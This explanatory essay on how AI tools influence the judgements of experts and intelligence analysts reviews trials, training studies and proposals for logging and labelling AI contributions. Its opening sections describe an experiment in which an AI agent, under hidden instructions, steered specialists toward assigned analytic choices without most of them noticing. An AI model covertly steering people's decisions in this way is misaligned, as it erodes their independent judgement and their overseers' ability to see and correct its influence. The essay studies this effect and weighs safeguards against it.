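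An AI can influence people's judgements even when there is no known right answer. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 specialists in causal inference (methods for estimating something's effect without a controlled experiment) for a randomised trial, published in October 2026 as *Who's Aligned to Whom?* Each specialist worked with an AI agent that had hidden instructions to favour one of two reasonable options at each decision. The specialists usually chose the option the agent favoured, and few mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

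### Five decisions about a farm programme

Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), starts from the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions. To test this, the researchers invented a farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3–4% to justify the programme, according to a Chinese news report on the trial, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026).

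Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions, the first four of them analytical:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Levels adjustment | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
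| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

These choices can determine the answer. Suppose that output rose from 100 to 108 units on farms using the service and from 96 to 102 on the other farms. A levels comparison compares the two groups' final output, after adjusting for known differences between them. If there is nothing to adjust for, this comparison suggests that the service raised output by about 6%, enough for the board to keep it. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed. Farms using the service gained 8 units and the others gained 6, so the estimated effect is only 2 units, or about 2%, and the board should end the service. Each method relies on an assumption about how the farms would have done without the service, and the data may not show which assumption is right.

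The participants used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent was instructed to argue for its assigned side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other side.

### Measuring influence with a coin flip

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The two resulting groups should be alike on average in everything else, so the agent's influence on a decision is

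share choosing option A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

Suppose 80% of specialists would choose difference-in-differences without any help. If they ignore the agent, about 80% will choose it whichever method the agent is randomly assigned to favour, and the influence is zero. If 95% choose it when the agent favours it and 45% when the agent favours the other method, the influence is 50 percentage points. We can calculate this without knowing which method is better.

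Across the four analytical decisions, the influence was 72 points. Herdağdelen and colleagues also express this as participants going with the agent's lean 86% of the time. The two figures agree because a coin flip set the agent's lean, so someone who ignored the agent would still match it half the time, and 50 + 72 ÷ 2 = 86. The 72-point figure is easier to interpret because it implies that in roughly 72% of decisions, or more if some people reacted against the agent, the participant would have chosen the other option if the agent had leaned the other way.

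### How the agent's lean reached the recommendation

In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. Many participants probably had no opinion yet, so the agent was helping to form their opinions rather than changing them. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. The agent's disagreement raised the chance of switching by 53 percentage points, which implies that about 7% switched when it agreed with them.

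KIberblick reports that participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of decisions. More experience, higher self-rated expertise and lower trust in AI did not reliably protect people from the agent's influence. However, the trial had 50 participants, so it would have detected only a large difference.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation, where its lean made a 17-point difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). By then participants had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so there was less left to argue about. The agent may also have led participants to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but that effect was uncertain too (23 points, p = 0.110).

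The earlier choices mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's leans alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. The 82% figure is uncertain because four two-way leans can combine in 16 ways, and there were only about three participants per combination. Still, the farm figures above show how an agent could largely determine a recommendation by influencing the choice of method, without commenting on the recommendation itself.

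An intelligence analyst might therefore scrutinise an AI's conclusion about the naval base but miss how the AI influenced the earlier steps of the analysis. If the AI suggests comparing the loading with the last three exercises, "exercise" becomes the natural answer. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" could have this kind of influence, because a first draft written by a tool will often contain the first position on the question.

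### What the participants knew about the agent

The agent was transparent in one respect, since it gave honest reasons. Every participant got these reasons, so the trial cannot show how much the reasons added to a bare recommendation. Among the medical students in Wuhan, the recommendation alone produced most of the effect.

Participants did not know that the agent had been assigned a side, and none of them guessed. The trial therefore did not test whether telling them would have helped. People who knew the agent was instructed to argue for difference-in-differences would probably have discounted its arguments or asked for the case against that method.

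Most agents in ordinary use have no assigned side to disclose, but they can still favour one. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A developer could report that figure to users, as it might report accuracy. Analysts would then know that the tool nearly always recommends one method, and might consider the other. Nobody in the trial saw such a figure, so its effect is unknown.

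Other features of the trial limit how far the results apply to analysts. It used a single task with synthetic data, and nearly a third of the participants had two years' experience or less in analysis. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, whereas an analyst who has followed a navy for ten years may have firmer opinions. An agent told to take a side may also argue harder than an ordinary one. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started, though an effect of 72 points is too large for this to matter much.

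### Whether following a good argument is a failure

The participants are easy to defend, because both options were reasonable, the agent argued honestly, and people normally learn by adopting good arguments from others. Their work also seems to have been sound. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it, and median times of 65 minutes with AI and 90 minutes without. All 50 participants in the trial had an agent, so the analyses without AI were not part of the randomised comparison, and part of the gap may reflect differences in who did them. But even a much smaller gap would be a good reason to use the agent.

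Most participants would apparently have accepted the opposite argument just as readily, whereas someone who had weighed both cases would usually reach the same judgement whichever case the agent argued. According to KIberblick, the agent seldom explained why a competent specialist might choose the other option, and participants often didn't ask. Herdağdelen and colleagues cannot tell whether participants were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

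Letting an agent choose between two equally good options does not harm that decision. The harm comes when the reader of the report sees one recommendation and doesn't know that an equally sound analysis would have supported the opposite. In the farm example, an analyst who followed the agent but reported both the 6% and the 2% would have served the board well, unlike one who chose a method without AI and reported only one figure. Following ICD 203's standards on uncertainty and alternatives would prevent much of this harm, whether or not the analyst used AI.

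It would not solve a second problem, which is that many analysts may use the same model. Suppose three agencies each have a 70% chance of being right about the naval base, and the minister starts with no view either way. If they work independently and all conclude that it is an exercise, the odds in favour are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 13 to 1, a probability of about 93%. If all three took their answer from the same model, the probability is still 70%. A minister who treated the three answers as independent would be counting one source three times, as with the five reports that all go back to one harbour official. To avoid this mistake, the minister needs to know what the AI contributed.

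### Pfaff's proposal to record the AI's part

Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, proposed such a record in June 2026. Her essay *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* appeared in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. Pfaff argues that earlier technologies mostly changed what analysts had to work with, for example by providing more data or speeding up collection, while generative AI takes part in the reasoning. It can influence how analysts frame a problem and which explanations they consider, long before anyone writes a conclusion.

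Pfaff first recommends "epistemic transparency" protocols, which would require analysts to separate the AI's contributions from human ones and describe their prompts. Other recommendations include using several AI models to avoid converging on the same answer, protecting dissent, and keeping audit logs so that agencies can investigate when AI-derived judgements lead to mistakes. Pfaff argues for these measures but does not test them.

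Seeing the prompts would help a reviewer because a question can steer the answer. An analyst who asks "What evidence is there of an exercise?" will get a different summary from one who asks what the ships are preparing for. Separating the AI's contributions from the analyst's is harder, partly for the same reason Pfaff wants it done. If an agent suggests the comparison with past exercises and the analyst then writes every sentence, labelling each sentence by its writer would credit the whole report to the analyst, even though the AI supplied the idea behind it.

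### Memory and logs

The trial suggests that agencies should not rely on analysts' memory for this record. Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately. But only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their justifications, while 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers asked people to justify their choices, and a good justification refers to the farms rather than to whoever suggested the idea. More people might have mentioned the agent if asked directly what it had contributed. Two specialists who have never met may also defend difference-in-differences with the same textbook argument, so some of the repeated arguments would have appeared anyway, although this does not explain the near-verbatim passages.

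There are other reasons to doubt self-reports. Turner argues from the trial that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture, and felt reliance also differed from measured reliance among Hood's imagery analysts. People overlook influences other than AI too. In an experiment described by the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, manipulated asking prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

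An automatic log does not depend on anyone noticing the influence. It can record who first raised an option, what the agent argued and whether the analyst asked for opposing arguments. To be useful, it would have to cover more than the prompts Pfaff mentions. In the trial, the agent's bias came from hidden instructions, so a list of the participants' prompts would have looked neutral. A full log would also include those instructions, the model's version and its replies.

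Even a full log would not show a bias that comes from the model's training. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), which tests whether agents analyse identical numbers differently when the subject changes, points out that decision records rarely include the beliefs that guide an agent's choices. An agency could look for these beliefs by running the same question several times with different models, which Pfaff's recommendation to use more than one model would allow.

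A log also can't show whether what an analyst saw changed their judgement. An analyst who favoured the "exercise" interpretation all along and one whom the agent persuaded could leave identical records. The researchers could use the coin flip to separate influence from agreement only because they compared many people. Agencies could do the same in training by giving analysts an invented case and randomly varying which interpretation the tool supports. They could then measure how strongly their analysts follow a tool, but not whether it swayed a particular report.

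### Rules on labelling AI work

US agencies already have some rules on disclosing AI. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* describes a standard for how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reports and AI services, including generative systems, in the products they circulate. This appears to be ICS 206-01, which ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists under the directive on sourcing. The standard's title refers to publicly available information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence, so it may not cover a tool that summarises secret reports from agents.

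A rule that analysts must cite AI as a source works well when they take a fact or a translation from it. The rule fits the trial poorly because the participants' estimates came from the cooperative's data, which they could have cited correctly without revealing that an agent had recommended the method.

NGA labels products that no human hands have touched. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said that the president and military commanders need to understand the label, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov. But once an analyst edits a product, the label no longer fits, even if the AI made every important choice. A reader who sees no label could wrongly conclude that the judgement was independent of AI.

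The agencies have had a general directive on AI, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, since January 2025. Pfaff nevertheless wrote in June 2026 that current policy and tradecraft frameworks were inadequate for determining how to audit AI's influence. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* likewise treats it as an open question how analysts should distinguish AI-enabled synthesis from human judgement.

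In the 119th U.S. Congress, which began in 2025, a Senate intelligence bill included a section on the "clear labeling of artificial intelligence outputs for targeting workflows". Going by that heading, the requirement would cover the selection of military targets but not assessments of, for example, what a foreign navy intends.

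## Training, accuracy figures and answering before seeing the AI

A record of what an AI contributed to a report helps readers and reviewers after the report is written. To change how analysts check AI outputs while they are still working, an agency can train them, tell them how often a tool is right, or control when they see its answer. Of these, only training seems to have been tested on its own in an experiment with intelligence analysts, and that training covered spotting fake images, which is a different skill from checking an AI's claims.

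### A half-hour lesson on fake images

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study that taught 32 US government intelligence analysts to tell AI-generated images from photographs. Each analyst judged 40 images before a 30-minute lesson and 40 after it, which gave 2,544 usable judgements.

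In the lesson, an expert went through 50 AI-generated images and pointed out mistakes in anatomy, style, physics, how objects work, and cultural or historical detail. Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026) gives two examples, waxy skin and a stethoscope whose two earpieces merge into a loop. The expert also showed seven real photographs with ordinary flaws, such as compression damage, so analysts would not take every oddity as proof of a fake.

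If the images shown after the lesson happened to be easier, scores could rise even if the lesson had no effect. The researchers therefore split the images into two sets. One group saw set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other group saw them in the opposite order, so both sets had scores from trained and untrained analysts.

Kamali and colleagues report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 15.4. They attribute most of this to real photographs, where they report a gain of 14.2 points. Both figures seem to come from the wrong part of their statistical model. Their published coefficients imply these scores:

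| | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% | 6 |
| Set B | 68% | 73% | 5 |

The group that went from set B to set A improved by 10 points and the group that went from A to B improved by 1, so the average gain is about 5.5 points. The published figure of 9 points is the difference between those two improvements. That difference could appear even if the lesson had no effect, if set A were 4.5 points easier than set B, because the first group would appear to improve by 4.5 points and the second to get worse by the same amount.

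A gain of 5.5 points is still worthwhile for a half-hour lesson. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 2 to 9 points, so the lesson probably did help. The paper's breakdown by experience in digital forensics is consistent with this estimate. Gains in three groups of roughly equal size were 9.2, 5.4 and 2.0 points, which average about 5.5.

The same correction reverses the finding about real photographs. Accuracy rose by about 8 points on AI-generated images and by about 3 on real ones, though the second gain could easily be due to chance. The analysts did not become more likely to call real images fake. By contrast, Kamali and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training improved people's detection of AI-made faces by nearly 20 points but made them 5 points worse at recognising real ones.

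Every analyst had the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from practice on the first 40 images. The second test followed immediately, so the results don't show how long the benefit lasted. The images came from 2024 generators, and newer ones make fewer obvious mistakes. Matthew Groh, who gave the lesson, could still find errors in pictures ChatGPT made in 2026, such as warped strings on a tennis racket, but an agency would have to keep updating the lesson's examples.

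### A fake image and a false claim

An AI-generated image may contain visible signs that it was generated, but a false sentence in a summary can be perfectly written, and an analyst can discover the error only by comparing the sentence with other information. If the summary of the fifty naval reports leaves out the hospital ship, practice at spotting odd phrasing will not reveal the omission.

Even for images, authenticity is often only part of the question. A real photograph of a hospital ship at the pier could be a year old. Kamali and colleagues mention a fake picture from December 2025 that showed a railway bridge in Lancaster, England, badly damaged after a small earthquake. Network Rail stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, delaying 32 services. Inspecting the bridge was slower than studying the picture, but Network Rail mainly needed to know whether the bridge was safe,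 and the inspection established that.

The analysts in this experiment also had no AI advice to accept or reject, so the experiment could not measure overreliance. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) argues for training in how to use AI outputs, including how to distinguish work that analysts could have done themselves from work that they could not. The distinction is useful because it affects whether an analyst can check an output by redoing the work. The paper does not test such training.

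A comparable experiment on checking would not be hard to design. Trainers could show analysts summaries with known omissions and altered wording, then test them on new summaries and count the errors they caught and the correct statements they rejected.

### Telling people how often the AI is right

Showing people an AI's accuracy figure is quicker than training them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested such figures with 545 people recruited online. The participants read transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and two of them were lying. They guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI's guess, and could then keep their own or switch.

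Each participant judged five transcripts, chosen so that the GPT-4-based AI was right on one, two or three of them. Half the participants learned this figure before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Told the figure? | Own guesses correct | Switched to the AI's guess | Final guesses correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
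| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

With the worst AI, people who did not know its accuracy ended up 4.6 points below their unaided score, while those who knew it lost almost nothing. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe this as a recovery, but both groups finished with about 25% correct. The informed group had started lower, probably by chance, since both groups made their first guesses under identical conditions.

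The result for the 40% AI is better evidence that the figure helped. Informed participants finished 6.5 points ahead, a significant difference, although they were already about 2 points ahead before seeing any advice.

In the researchers' model, people switch to the AI's answer if they think it is more likely to be right than their own. An accuracy figure therefore changes their decision only if their confidence in their own answer lies between the accuracy they expected of the AI and the accuracy they are told. For example, someone who is 50% sure of their answer and expects the AI to be right 60% of the time will switch. If told that the AI is right 40% of the time, they will keep their own answer, but if told 55%, they will still switch.

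Participants expected the AI to get about three of the five right, which was correct for the best AI. This explains why disclosing its accuracy changed little. The model also suggests that disclosing a higher accuracy than people expect would make them rely on an AI more, which may be what happened in the cancer detection task that the Psychonomic Society described.

People sometimes follow an AI even when they know it is inaccurate. With three contestants, a random guess is right a third of the time, so an AI with 20% accuracy is worse than guessing, and participants had reason to treat its choice as the least likely of the three. Participants who were told its accuracy still switched to its answer in 14% of cases.

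The accuracy figure in the experiment was unusually informative because it described the AI's performance on the same five transcripts that the participant was judging. A developer can only report past performance, and new cases may be harder, as airport officers using Facewise found with photos of siblings. Nobody seems to have tested accuracy figures separately with intelligence analysts. The fuller version of READIT included validation results, but it also included so many other features that the effect of those results can't be isolated.

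### Answering first

An analyst cannot tell from an AI system's average accuracy which of its answers is wrong. People who work out their own answer first can compare it with the AI's, and a disagreement might prompt them to look again.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to interrupt quick decisions and make people think, which they call "cognitive forcing functions". People had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. In the experiment, 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

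| | No AI | AI's suggestion and explanation shown at once | One of the three forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Rating of the system as complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people without an AI still did far better on those meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point gain there should have raised overall accuracy by about 5 points. It rose by only 1, so people probably also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions.

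People found the forcing designs significantly more complex than getting the suggestion immediately, but the difference in trust was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues also report that the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. This held for the complete task, which included choosing a replacement, but when the AI was wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (21 and 17 points).

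This is only indirect evidence for answering first. The results for the three designs did not differ significantly, and the figures above combine them.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three forcing measures did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people's judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The medical students in Wuhan also answered first, and those who had been right often abandoned their answer when the AI gave a different one, even without an explanation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts who had already made their own estimates from pathology images moved them about halfway towards the AI's, even when this made them less accurate.

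With yes-or-no questions, where people cannot settle on a number in between, they can instead rely too little on the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own answer differed from the AI's, they resisted 80% of its wrong advice but accepted only 34% of its correct advice. Answering first may therefore replace some overreliance with underreliance.

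For an analyst with fifty reports and a deadline this afternoon, the main drawback of answering first is the time it takes. Forming an independent judgement would mean reading most of the reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The analyst could instead spend five minutes writing down what evidence would distinguish a blockade from an exercise before opening the summary. Checking the summary against that list, the analyst might notice that it didn't mention hospital ships or cancelled leave. No experiment has tested either approach with analysts. The airport officers answered first with both versions of Facewise, so that experiment cannot show whether answering first helped them.

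### Keeping the two answers apart

Berger and colleagues suggest another way to use independent answers, so that nobody has to judge whether to believe the AI. One person and the AI each answer without seeing the other's response. If they agree, that answer is used, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

The researchers combined answers people had already given to calculate how well keeping the answers separate would have worked. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The second person had to step in in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Four of the datasets also included AI explanations, in 16 forms, and keeping the answers separate was more accurate than showing people 11 of them.

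Separate answers were 10.4 points more accurate than AI advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those effects stayed fixed, the method would improve overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 53% of the time (11.9 ÷ (10.4 + 11.9)). The AIs in these datasets were right 77% of the time.

The procedure accepts an answer without further checking whenever the first person and the AI agree. This is risky in intelligence work because both may have relied on the same planted announcement of an exercise. The procedure also works only for questions with a few clear answers, so an agency could use it to decide whether a satellite image contains a missile launcher, but not to check a one-page summary.

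### Which predictions to show

Another approach is to let the AI decide some cases and give people the rest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), using statements based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to match how often such statements were true, and told participants so. Participants could look things up online and earned more for accurate answers.

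The first stage, in July 2024, measured how accurate 1,501 people were when they saw each level of AI confidence. When the AI gave a probability of about 57%, people were right on about 64% of statements, more than if they had followed the AI. When it gave about 81%, they were right on about 79%, slightly fewer than if they had followed it.

This suggests letting the AI decide when it is more likely to be right than a person who has seen its probability. If the AI gives a statement probability x of being true, following the AI will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. For these participants, the AI should decide when x is below 33% or above 69%.

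In the second stage, about 2,000 other people worked under five arrangements. The times below are averages over all statements, including those the AI decided, which count as zero.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
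| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Showing people every prediction was about 3.5 points better than showing them none. Letting the AI decide the high-confidence cases added another 2.6 points and more than halved the time. For the remaining cases, seeing the AI's probability made no significant difference, presumably because a probability near 50% gave people little information.

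Seeing the predictions also reduced checking somewhat. People reported using outside sources for 63% of statements when they saw the AI's probability and 69% when they did not. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as completely uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that participants did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident mainly because they put too much weight on their own information, rather than because they checked less. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. More warnings about AI errors could worsen this underreliance on the AI.

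The division of labour also depends on how good the AI is. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They calculated this from the earlier participants' results rather than from a new experiment.

No intelligence analysts took part, and the method needs statements with known answers, which analysts often lack. Agarwal and colleagues used about 42,000 of them to measure how well the AI's confidence predicted its accuracy. An agency could collect similar data for counting ships, but not for judging an admiral's intentions. Wikipedia's editors were also not trying to fool GPT-4o. If an adversary plants evidence, the cases in which the AI is most confident could include the ones an analyst most needs to check.
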